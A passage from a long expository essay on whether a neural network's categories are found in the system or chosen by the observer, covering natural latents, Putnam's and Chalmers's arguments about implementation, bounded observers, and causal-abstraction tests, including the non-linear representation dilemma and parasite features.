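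The last column shows how much shared information the ranges omit. Two ranges translate well but leave out most of what the halves have in common, so A is far from being a mediator. More tosses would not remove this conflict between translation and mediation. With 100,000 tosses, each half would leave only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about ten ranges, but the halves would share about 3.4 bits of finer detail that the ranges omit. The coin therefore has categories that translate reliably, but the data alone don't determine how fine they should be.

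A weaker definition, the stochastic natural latent, avoids the rounding. It requires only that each observable add little information about the variable once the other observable is known. The exact bias nearly qualifies. Doubling the data shrinks the standard error by a factor of √2, so the second half of the tosses adds half a bit, however many tosses there are. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, an ordinary one exists with comparable error, and they announced a proof in August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours of work. They still believed the claim, because in their numerical searches over small cases the best ordinary latent never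 had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof in August 2026.

Even if the 2025 proof holds, the ordinary latent may not match the concept people started with. In an example from the discussion of the proof, a room's temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither observation reveals the temperature. The variable that both reveal is probably just whether the room is cold enough for the mirror to fog.

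### Where the guarantee doesn't reach

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions, and it does not always hold when they disagree slightly. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader hoped that a much more capable system would still have counterparts of human concepts wherever it predicts only slightly better than people do. The reply was that this doesn't follow in general. One version of the theorem does hold under small disagreements, but it relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and that no real system can carry out.

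A natural latent may also not exist. An exactly redundant variable can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so f₁(x₁) must equal f₂(x₂) whenever x₁ and x₂ can occur together. If every combination is possible, the variable can only be a constant. Consider two sensors that each read 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. A constant latent leaves 0.53 bits of dependence between them. A latent that copies one sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its value when only the other sensor is available. Both errors are large for sensors that each carry one bit. Predictive equivalence, by contrast, always produces some classes, though there may be infinitely many.

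Factor analysis, a standard way of explaining test scores by a few hidden traits, has a related problem. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats it as a minimal model of a generative neural network. The factors remain indeterminate even when researchers know how many there are and have chosen a rotation. These factors are mediators, but noisy scores do not determine their values, so the factors lack the redundancy that translation requires.

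Someone also has to decide what X₁ and X₂ are. A reader of an earlier version of *Natural Latents* imagined taking one doughnut from each of three boxes. All the boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The whole doughnuts may then have no natural latent, even though their sizes have one. Another reader suggested splitting each doughnut into size and flavour, but then saw that a method free to split things in any way would also find an "abstraction" shared by car tyres, hydrogen atoms and philosophy papers, because almost everything is slightly correlated. Another proposal was to define the parts by their location in space and time, since an agent's sensors occupy particular places. That helps with portions of gas, but its implications for text are less clear, because the topic of a paragraph and the grammar of its sentences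 occupy the same words.

Adragna raises the opposite problem, that there may be far too many natural latents. All dogs share whatever makes them dogs, but grey three-legged dogs also share their colour and number of legs, and every other subset of dogs has its own common properties. This leaves open which of these latents we should expect a system to learn.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles such overlapping categories better. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural* explains that a model in this theory can have a separate latent variable for each subset of the observations. The model scores perfectly on a subset if the entropies of all the variables that contribute to it add up to the entropy of the observations in it. If two models score perfectly on every subset, each variable in one, taken together with the more general variables above it, determines and is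 determined by its counterpart in the other. "Grey three-legged dog" could then sit below "dog" rather than being an alternative to it. The result that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other is a special case of this. However, a perfect score requires that a single observation reveal every variable above it, and *Condensation and Relevance* notes that the theory also assumes agreement on a few given observables. The theory organises the many possible categories but doesn't determine which of them a network of limited size will learn.

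### Criticism and tests on networks

The best-known critique of the research programme, *Natural Abstractions*, predates the 2025 theorem. In it, Erik, Leon and Lawrence separated the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. They found that several key claims lacked theoretical support and doubted that more theory was a good way to find out whether systems converge. Wentworth largely accepted that the claims lacked support. He had assumed from experience with physics that the constraints linking distant parts of the world can be summarised in a few numbers, but conceded that this may not be true in general.

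*Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis more directly, and its author acknowledges a large overlap with an earlier post whose title calls natural abstractions "observer-dependent". One critic asked what would count as evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems with different abstractions do not. Its defenders can answer that it is about which environments lead learners to converge, but then it is testable only if they specify those environments in advance.

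For neural networks, the largest gap is between categories in the data and the network's activations. Suppose Bob is a language model and B is its whole internal state. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this state practically always determines the prompt, so any category that depends only on the prompt is a function of the state, whether or not the category is natural. The *Natural Latents* theorem adds nothing here, because it doesn't limit how complicated that function may be. It also doesn't show that the network computes the category or uses it later. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a proponent warned that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused".

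Direct tests on trained networks have been informal. One researcher compared small image generators that were trained on the same data and turn a short list of numbers into a picture. The researcher adjusted the inputs until two generators produced nearly the same picture, then calculated how small changes to the input could change the picture. The results for the two generators roughly matched. Within a generator, separate patches of the picture also depended strongly on the same few directions in the input space and were otherwise close to independent, much as mediation and redundancy would suggest. The researcher described this as rough heuristic testing. It compared inputs and pictures and revealed little about the layers in between. An earlier experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits had failed because a handful of misclassified or barely classified images dominated the results.

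## The view that categories are chosen by the observer

Each of the first four answers requires a person to choose something. For predictive equivalence, someone must choose what to predict, and for causal abstraction, a candidate model. For a dictionary of directions, someone must choose its size, and for natural latents, how to divide the data into parts. According to the fifth answer, the categories come from these choices, so whoever describes a system decides which of its states count as the same. Wolfram's *Observer Theory* characterises observation in general as "equivalencing together different states".

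People who hold this view can accept that some descriptions are more useful than others, but they deny that a useful description reveals a grouping the system already had.

### A rotating point read in two ways

Kolen imagines a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is to the right of a fixed line and "l" if it is to the left. Each turn of the wheel produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and Kolen calls this sequence a sentence. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between checks, the only sentences are rrrrllll, rrrrlll and rrrllll. Any fixed speed gives at most three sentences, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one.

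Slower wheels produce longer runs. Kolen pools the sentences from wheels of many speeds into one language, much as a linguist describes English from many speakers. Recognising this language requires comparing the number of l's with the number of r's. The runs can be arbitrarily long, so no finite machine can do this, just as none can recognise balanced brackets. Adding a stack (a pile of symbols from which the machine can take only the top one) to a finite machine is enough, so the language is context-free.

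Now suppose the observer divides the circle into three regions and writes "r", "c" or "l". Each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length. A machine with one stack can check the c's against the r's, but doing so uses up its record of the r's, leaving nothing to check the l's against. The language is therefore context-sensitive and requires a more powerful machine, even though the wheel turns exactly as before. Kolen concludes that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a system counts as equivalent to a finite automaton.

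No wheel turning at a constant speed produces either language, since a finite machine can handle three sentences, or the seven possible with three regions. But Kolen and Pollack (1993) argue in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* that both languages can appear in one deterministic system, depending on how the observer measures it. In that system, a chaotic process slowly varies the speed of rotation.

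The example shows that the complexity of a record depends on the measurement, but not that the classes of states do. Suppose the wheel turns in a known direction and at a known speed, by an irrational fraction of a full turn between checks. Any two starting positions will then eventually give different records, whether the observer uses two regions or three. Predictive equivalence therefore puts every position in its own class in both cases.

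The choice of regions affects the classes if the direction is unknown. With two regions, a dot moving clockwise gives the same record as its mirror image moving anticlockwise. With three regions, the order of the letters shows the direction. The observer with three regions therefore has more classes, but the extra ones reflect a real difference in the motion that the other observer couldn't detect.

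### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further in the appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, where he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument and then answers it.

Putnam's example is an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. He considers an arbitrary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07.

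1. Outside radiation and gravity constantly affect the rock, so it is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice.
2. Let s₁ be the set of states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. Group s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ together as a, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ together as b.
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, while the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

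The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, because the labels can be chosen to match whatever sequence the automaton produces. It relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) calls the simple mapping account. On this account, a system performs a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states makes the transitions match. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in implementing the right computation, which he said would imply that a rock has a mind too. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation.

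Language models also satisfy the premise in step 1. Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts practically always lead to different states. If people may group states however they like, they can read almost any sequence of categories into a model's processing of one text.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the obvious objection that a and b are arbitrary collections, unlike real physical states, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Every many-to-one grouping puts together states that differ in some way.

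### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam matches only one run of the automaton. In a real implementation, the system would move to b from any state in a, however it reached a. The rock doesn't meet this condition, since a slightly different environment could have pushed it from a into a state that belongs to neither group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a rock warms in the morning sun and someone labels four of its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1. In the evening, the rock might cool from the first of these temperatures instead of warming, and the labels would no longer describe how it changes.

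An implementation must also have the right transitions for inputs it did not receive. Suppose someone reads the string "abaa" aloud to a rock and labels the rock's five successive states 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, which is the correct running count of a's. If the string had been "bbbb", the correct count would have stayed at 0, but nothing would have kept the rock in the state labelled 0.

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to see how far it can go. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a sequence of new states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at its first setting, we label the clock's successive states with the successive states of the automaton. If this run never reaches some of the automaton's states, we turn the dial to its second setting and label a new run that starts from one of them, repeating this until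 every state is covered. All the transitions the automaton requires now hold, including those that did not occur.

Dehghani proposes ruling out arbitrary labels by requiring closure and well-separated regions for different categories. These conditions exclude the rock but not a clock whose positions are far apart. Chalmers accepts that the clock and dial implement the automaton, and concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind because their states only form chains that end in cycles.

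When an automaton takes inputs, the same state can lead to different next states, depending on the input. A clock that ignores its inputs no longer implements such an automaton, but an object that keeps a complete record of them can. Each sequence of inputs puts the object in a new state, which we can label with whatever state the automaton would reach after that sequence. If the object also has a dial for the states that no input sequence reaches, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. Chalmers's example is a machine that tests whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the result. On this definition, a much simpler machine that always outputs 0, and also has a dial and a record of its inputs, implements the prime-testing machine.

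A transformer also keeps a record of the text it has read, because it stores activations from earlier positions and these determine that text. If any grouping of its whole states is allowed, the transformer implements every finite automaton that gives the same answers as it does on texts that fit in its context window, leaving aside states that no text would reach.

Requiring the coarsest grouping that predicts the outputs would remove the false prime test, because all histories of a machine that always outputs 0 belong to a single predictive class. But it would also remove the prime test from a machine that really performs one and still always outputs 0. Chalmers wants an account that distinguishes the two machines.

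His solution is to divide the state into components, each of which must correspond to a separate physical region. He calls the result a combinatorial-state automaton. In the two-switch version of the counting network, for example, the rule for reading an a makes each switch's new setting depend on the other's old one. An implementation needs a separate region for each switch, and the rule must hold for every combination of settings. Interchange interventions test something similar when they combine parts of states from different runs.

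A record of the inputs is no longer enough. Suppose each region keeps its own list, and someone combines A's region from one run with B's region from another. A's next setting should depend on B's current one, but A's region contains only A's list. To get every combination right, each region would have to copy the contents of all the others at every step. With three regions, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, which is impossible for any realistic object.

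### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers admits that his definition still includes these impossibly large systems, and suggests that a further condition on their causal structure might exclude them. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict. A computer with virtual memory can move a value around, so the value has no fixed location. Trained networks raise a similar problem when they spread a variable over many neurons.

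Dropping the requirement altogether would allow trivial implementations again. Chalmers shows that if each component can be any function of the whole state, a combinatorial-state automaton is no harder to implement than an ordinary one. A usable definition has to allow some ways of re-expressing the state and forbid others. Sutter and colleagues show, with a theorem, that the same problem arises for causal abstractions of neural networks.

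In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, Brown objects that these automata are too powerful because they can perform any computation in a single step. Dividing the state into parts therefore does little to show which algorithm a system follows if the rule connecting the parts can be arbitrarily complicated.

A system may correctly implement more than one automaton. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many, at different levels of detail, and accepts that our choice among them may depend on our purposes. He says this makes descriptions relative to observers only in a weak sense, because whether a given description fits is still an objective question. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several different complex automata at the same time. If so, these theories can rule out false groupings of states but still leave more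 than one that is correct.

Some philosophers don't accept the requirement about transitions that did not occur. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program over a finite period. Schweizer defends the simple mapping account and argues that the version of the computational theory of mind it threatens is not worth keeping. Chalmers agrees that a rock can match a trace, so the dispute is about whether a trace is enough. A trace might be enough to determine what a system experiences during one run, because it is hard to see how events that never happened could affect that experience. A researcher who wants to know how a network will treat its next input needs more than a trace, and can run the network again to check.

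### Contexts and stable partitions

Atmanspacher and beim Graben let the observer choose which distinctions to make, but then test the choice against the system's dynamics. They call this contextual emergence. A description of the brain's neurons provides necessary but not sufficient conditions for a description of mental states, and the context provides the remaining conditions. Someone interested in sleep might sort brain states into those that accompany waking and those that accompany sleeping, while someone interested in the contents of experience would need many more classes.

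The resulting partition must be stable, so that small changes in the dynamics don't destroy the pattern of transitions. Atmanspacher and beim Graben describe two ways to achieve this. In the first, the system settles into one class or cycles through several, as with waking and sleeping. In the second, which is for chaotic systems, they look for a generating partition, in which the full sequence of classes over time identifies the system's exact state.

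For example, one simple chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and repeats. One observer records whether the number is at least one half, which gives its binary digits one by one. This partition is generating because the digits identify the starting number. Another observer records whether the number lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Starting from 0.1 gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, while starting from 0.9 gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. At each step the two numbers are equally far from 0.5, so this observer can never tell the two starting points apart.

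The first observer can work out the second observer's record, because a number lies in the middle half exactly when its first two binary digits differ, but the second can't work out the first's. Atmanspacher and beim Graben count two partitions as compatible only if each determines the other, so they call partitions like these incompatible.

This standard is demanding, since people usually adopt categories to discard detail. The middle-half partition fails it even though, for a random starting number, its record is as regular as a series of fair coin tosses. Generating partitions are also very hard to find, and researchers know them explicitly for only a few systems. But the general approach doesn't depend on this standard. The observer proposes a category, and the system's dynamics can provide evidence against it. Atmanspacher and beim Graben would treat instability as a strong argument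 against a psychological category, even if experience made the category seem plausible.

### Observers with limited memory and time

Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, defines sameness relative to a limited observer. The observer acts on an environment whose state is hidden and receives observations in return. Nixon models the observer as a machine that has at most m internal states and can act for at most T steps. Two histories are equivalent if, for every such machine, they give the same probabilities for all future observations.

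The choice of m, T and the kind of machine determines the classes. Nixon proves that they form the smallest description that preserves everything these observers could detect, and that this description is unique up to relabelling. Allowing more machines can split classes but never merge them. In one of Nixon's examples, a machine that chooses at random between actions A and B at each step can distinguish two histories, while a machine that always takes A or one that always takes B cannot.

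In the network that counts a's modulo 4, the observer's actions are the symbols and the observations are the yes-or-no answers. The table shows the classes for observers who can see the current answer.

| What else the observer can do | Classes of counts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {0}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Supply any number of b's, but no a's | {0}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Supply one further symbol of either kind | {0}, {1, 2}, {3} |
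| Supply two or more further symbols of either kind | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} |

An observer who can supply only one more symbol treats counts 1 and 2 as the same, because telling them apart takes at least two a's. Count 3 stays separate because a single a changes the answer to "yes".

The grouping {0}, {1, 2}, {3} is not closed in the usual sense, since the symbol a moves count 1 to 2 and count 2 to 3, which belong to different classes. Nixon's theorem avoids this problem by letting the classes depend on the time remaining. After supplying the one symbol, the observer has no moves left and can no longer separate 2 from 3. An observer who could supply one symbol now and another later would need a separate class for each of the four counts from the start.

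The partition therefore depends on the observer's limits, but not every partition is possible. An observer who sees the present answer and learns about the state only through further answers can arrive at no more than five of the 4,140 partitions of the network's states. Each continuation gives "yes" for only one count, so the observer can single out counts but can't group them by parity. No continuation reveals m, the record of the last symbol.

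Nixon's guarantee covers only goals that depend on what the observer sees and does. In Tiger, a standard planning puzzle, the penalty for opening a door depends on whether a tiger is behind it, which the observer can't see directly. Nixon's bound on the resulting error is too loose to be useful. The exact procedure for finding the classes also takes time that grows exponentially with T. Nixon tested it on small problems, and nobody can yet compute the classes for a language model.

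### Purposes and mistakes

One claim about observers is that a grouping depends on a purpose, including what someone can measure and wants to predict. The counting network supports this claim, since observers with different limits need different classes. Atmanspacher and beim Graben give another example, a toy world in which only orange objects are edible, so an agent can survive with two colour categories, orange and everything else. An agent with other needs might require more.

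The first claim doesn't imply the second, that any grouping will do once someone has set a purpose. The same examples contradict the second claim. In the toy world, an agent that separated green from everything else would put food and inedible objects in the same category. The observer with one symbol left can merge counts 1 and 2 but would make a mistake by merging 2 and 3.

Putnam's construction allows any grouping because the labels only have to fit what has already happened. The labels don't help predict what the rock will do at 12:08. To choose a label for that minute, we would have to work out the automaton's next state separately and then assign it to whatever the rock did.

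A defender of the fifth answer can reply that purposes are unlimited, so someone could want almost any grouping. This is a good reason to doubt that one grouping is right for everyone, but wanting a distinction doesn't guarantee that the system makes it. An observer can read the last symbol from m in the counting network, but no grouping of states will recover it from a network that stores only the count.

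## Which mappings from network to category should be allowed

To test a causal abstraction, researchers usually re-express a network's state with an alignment map and then exchange parts of it, so the test is only as strict as the limits they place on the map. Chalmers had to make a similar choice about which parts of a physical system can count as its components.

### Giving an idle unit a role

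Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the hierarchical equality task, in which the answer is true if both pairs of inputs match or neither does. The circuit has two intermediate units. D₁ holds whether the first pair matches, and D₂ holds the answer. The output unit copies D₂, so changing D₁ alone never changes the output.

The two units can also be re-expressed as B₁, which equals D₁, and B₂, which is true when D₁ and D₂ agree. This map is invertible, and B₂ is true exactly when the second pair matches. In the new variables, the circuit appears to work out the two equalities and then compare them, and exchanges give the results that this algorithm predicts. For example, if B₁ and B₂ are both true and an exchange makes only B₁ false, D₂ must become false too, since otherwise B₂ would change. The output changes as predicted only because the map makes the exchange alter D₂ as well.

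A rule that allowed only linear maps would exclude this one. With true as +1 and false as −1, B₂ is the product of D₁ and D₂. Suppose the base input gives D₁ = −1, and the source input gives D₁ = +1 and the same D₂. The exchange must lower D₂ if it is +1 and raise it if it is −1, but a linear map would shift D₂ by the same amount in both cases.

### Any algorithm that solves the task

With no limit on the maps, the test can't reject any algorithm that gives the right answers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

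1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for finite texts and for images whose pixels take finitely many values.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
3. Every output remains possible from every layer, in the sense that some activation vector there makes it strictly the most probable.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
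5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The result covers the exchanges researchers normally test, in which the replacement values come from real inputs, possibly after other such exchanges.

In a simplified version of the proof, each input has a number n, and one layer should contain a single variable, V. The map re-expresses the layer's state for input n as (n, n, …, n). To get the value of V, it is then enough to read n from the first coordinate and look up what the algorithm computes for V on that input. The real construction is more general, but it also makes every coordinate identify the input.

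An exchange that takes the first coordinate from input 12 and the rest from input 7 gives the label (12, 7, …, 7). No real input has this label, so the inverse of the map can send it to any activation vector that isn't already in use. Sutter and colleagues choose a vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer for input 7 with V set to its value from input 12. Such vectors exist by the third assumption, and there are uncountably many because small changes to one don't change the most probable output. Only countably many labels need a vector, so an unused one is always available. The proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry the record of earlier variables forward.

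The map is in effect a table of correct answers for every possible exchange. The network only needs a distinct state for each input and some way to produce each output.

The network that counts a's modulo 4 violates the second assumption. It reaches the same state after "a" and "aaaaa", so no map can recover the string's length from that state. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random parameters almost surely satisfy the assumption, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that training preserves a similar property. The third assumption may fail in a language model whose last layer has too few dimensions for its vocabulary, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models can nearly always produce every token in practice.

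### Good scores on untrained networks

A suitable map may exist even if training can't find it. To test whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. They compared three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear one (a rotation or reflection), and an invertible neural network.

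With linear maps, accuracy for the model with both equalities dropped substantially by the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With the non-linear maps, it was near-perfect in all three layers. The equalities therefore seemed to be accessible early in the network and disappear later only when the maps were linear.

Sutter and colleagues then applied the search to a network with random parameters. With their most complex map, interchange-intervention accuracy still exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. The map must have learned much of the task itself.

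One exception was the algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first object, for which accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network's states do contain this information, but that the invertible network used as the map was too small to exploit it. So the maps that people can train in practice exclude some algorithms, but here the reason seems to be the size of the map rather than the network under study.

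The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a pear to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of such small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to extract. An untrained model still scored higher than a trained one, so a high score is poor evidence that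 a network has learned the algorithm.

The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and they improved roughly as the model's performance did.

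Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and non-linear maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps alone may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complicated they may be.

### Ways to restrict the maps

The most common answer is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results give this some support, because the linear scores followed what the model could do. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

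Evidence is also growing that networks store some things non-linearly. An often-cited example is that language models place the days of the week on a circle. A linear map can still pick out the plane that contains a circle. The count in the toy network also lies on a circle, and exchanging both coordinates of that plane works perfectly. A variable like B₂, which is a product of two coordinates, would be harder. A test that assumes linear storage would fail to find such variables, so it can't show whether a network has them.

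Another proposal is to penalise complicated maps. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or counting the length of its description against it, but neither settled the debate. Complexity is informative for alignment maps, since the maps required for Pythia became simpler as it learned the task. But someone would have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer, and different answers could favour different algorithms.

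Requiring a map to work on new inputs is more promising, because a table of answers is no use for an input that isn't in it. Sutter and colleagues emphasise that their theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs. When they tested a trained map on sentences with names it had not seen, accuracy was low. Their other maps did generalise to new test examples, including maps for untrained models. So it matters a great deal how different the new inputs are, and requiring a map to generalise to held-out data is too weak if those data reuse the same names.

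Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a map must generalise because explanation requires it. On their view, what a state represents depends partly on what causes it and what it causes, and the chosen causal model determines which parts of the network count as causes. Accepting almost any map would therefore allow far too many claims about what a network represents. Requiring generalisation narrows down these claims and also guards against overfitting. It is still unclear which unfamiliar cases a map has to handle.

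### When linear maps go wrong

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps, though limited, are not safe.

Their example is English grammar, where the number of the subject determines the verb, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Gender has no effect, so "the man" and "the woman" both take "is". If we add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections to other neurons, a language model that handles this correctly will still behave the same on every input. Yet a linear map can then make gender appear to control the verb.

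Suppose the gender neuron g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. A second coordinate, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is above zero. All the subjects are singular, with n = −1. The map re-expresses (g, n) as

(g, n − g).

This map is linear and invertible. The state for "the man", (−1, −1), becomes (−1, 0), and the state for "the woman", (1, −1), becomes (1, −2). If we replace the man's first coordinate with the woman's, we get (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1. The model now predicts "are". The replacement keeps the second coordinate, n − g, fixed, so changing g changes n by the same amount.

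*Parasite Features* uses its title phrase for a pair of directions where one separates the inputs into two groups and the other steers the output, but the model doesn't use the first to set the second. A map that links the two can pass the interchange test.

The paper proves when a linear map can do this. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular. Along the separating direction, the two groups lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a distance of more than d, and states within a group differ by at most s. The map multiplies the difference between two states by some factor λ and adds the result along the steering direction. Let L be a shift that is large enough to change the output from any starting point, and let e be the smallest distance from any state to a threshold where the output might change. The map then needs

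2dλ ≥ L and sλ < e.

The first inequality ensures that an exchange between groups changes the output, and the second ensures that an exchange within a group does not. A suitable λ exists whenever L/2d is less than e/s, which holds if the groups are tight and well separated enough.

Rotations are less flexible because they must read and write along the same direction. In the example, a rotation that mixes g and n equally would shift n by 1 instead of 2, which puts the state on the boundary between singular and plural. The rotation would also work if the gender neuron had larger values. The paper proves a version of the result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

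### Gender agreement and two-digit addition

Real models don't need an added neuron, because they already contain directions that separate sentences by gender. The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotated the whole state, applied another linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and exchanged one of those two.

In Pythia-1b, these maps made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, and they generally had a stronger effect than rotations alone. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B, where an exchange in the best layer made the target verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map made the target form about 12 to 13 times more likely, so a plain rotation may be enough to create a parasite feature in some models.

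This example is unlikely to mislead a researcher. Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with the subject's gender, and the model's ordinary answers would rule the idea out, since the model doesn't predict "are" after "the woman". The second experiment concerns an algorithm that people had seriously proposed.

To add 38 and 45, we add the ones digits, get 13, and carry a one to the tens. An earlier benchmark for interpretability methods suggested that language models may store whether there is a one to carry. If we replace this variable with its value from 21 + 34, which needs no carry, the model should answer 73 instead of 83. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such problems, but rotations had failed to find the variable. The slightly more flexible maps found a variable that controlled the answer as predicted.

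Sutter, Yao and colleagues doubt that Llama uses this variable. They moved states around the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. When they ran the same test on subject-verb agreement, the sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching singular or plural verb form.

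They also deleted the plane from Llama's state. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes left it at about 99.1% on average. This is good evidence that Llama doesn't need the plane, but it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The third and strongest reason is that maps trained to make the same carry distinction change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9 all reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%, even though none of these changes makes arithmetical sense. The success of the map that changes the answer by 10 is therefore weak evidence that Llama carries a one in this way. Llama may still store a carry variable in some other form.

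Generalising to new words, which the map for the name task failed to do, is not enough to rule out a parasite feature. In another test, the researchers gave Llama sentences saying that something was, for example, "awful and disappointing", and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic of the sentence (food or entertainment) control the answer. The map worked even on sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, where it made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. Nonsense variants like the ones for addition are a useful extra control, because they show how much a given kind of map can achieve when the proposed algorithm contributes nothing.

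### Illusions and rival algorithms

*Parasite Features* builds on an earlier warning by Makelov and colleagues about interpretability illusions. They described a case with two directions, one that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but normally doesn't vary between inputs. Exchanging values along a direction between the two activates a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect on the output isn't wrong in itself, since a genuine variable may not be perpendicular to all such directions. They also argued that the illusions may come from how people evaluate the method, and that whether these results count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

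That reply is weaker against parasite features. Both directions can be active in ordinary use, and an exchange can lead to a state that the model also reaches naturally from other inputs, so a check for unnatural states could miss the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object that the link between the directions is spurious because the model processes the two properties separately. They admit that "separately" is hard to define in a deep network. They offer two signs of it: the properties are unrelated in the training data, and moving along one direction doesn't shift the other's threshold. But a researcher who is unsure how a model adds can't always use these signs.

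Another problem is that more than one algorithm can fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reported that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that a single algorithm can align with different parts of it. This isn't always a sign of error. The counting network fits both the model with one four-valued count and the model with two switches, and each model can be translated into the other. The circuit with D₁ and D₂ is more troubling because D₁ has no effect in one description and a central role in the other.

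Even if only one algorithm fits, that match could still be a parasite feature. Parasite features also increase the number of algorithms that appear to fit.

### Blocks that keep their meaning

Even a correct match between network and category may stop holding when the coordinates change. Two researchers who train separate tools on the same network might each find a block of coordinates that represents a concept, but use different coordinates within it. Some methods provably recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates within it undetermined, a property called block identifiability. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask whether blocks recovered this way still support the same interventions.

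One theorem covers the case where each concept depends on one block of coordinates and interventions always set complete blocks. In this case, a change of representation preserves every abstraction of this kind if it first transforms the coordinates within each block in any invertible way and then possibly moves coordinates to new positions, provided that each concept is reassigned to the new positions of its block. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

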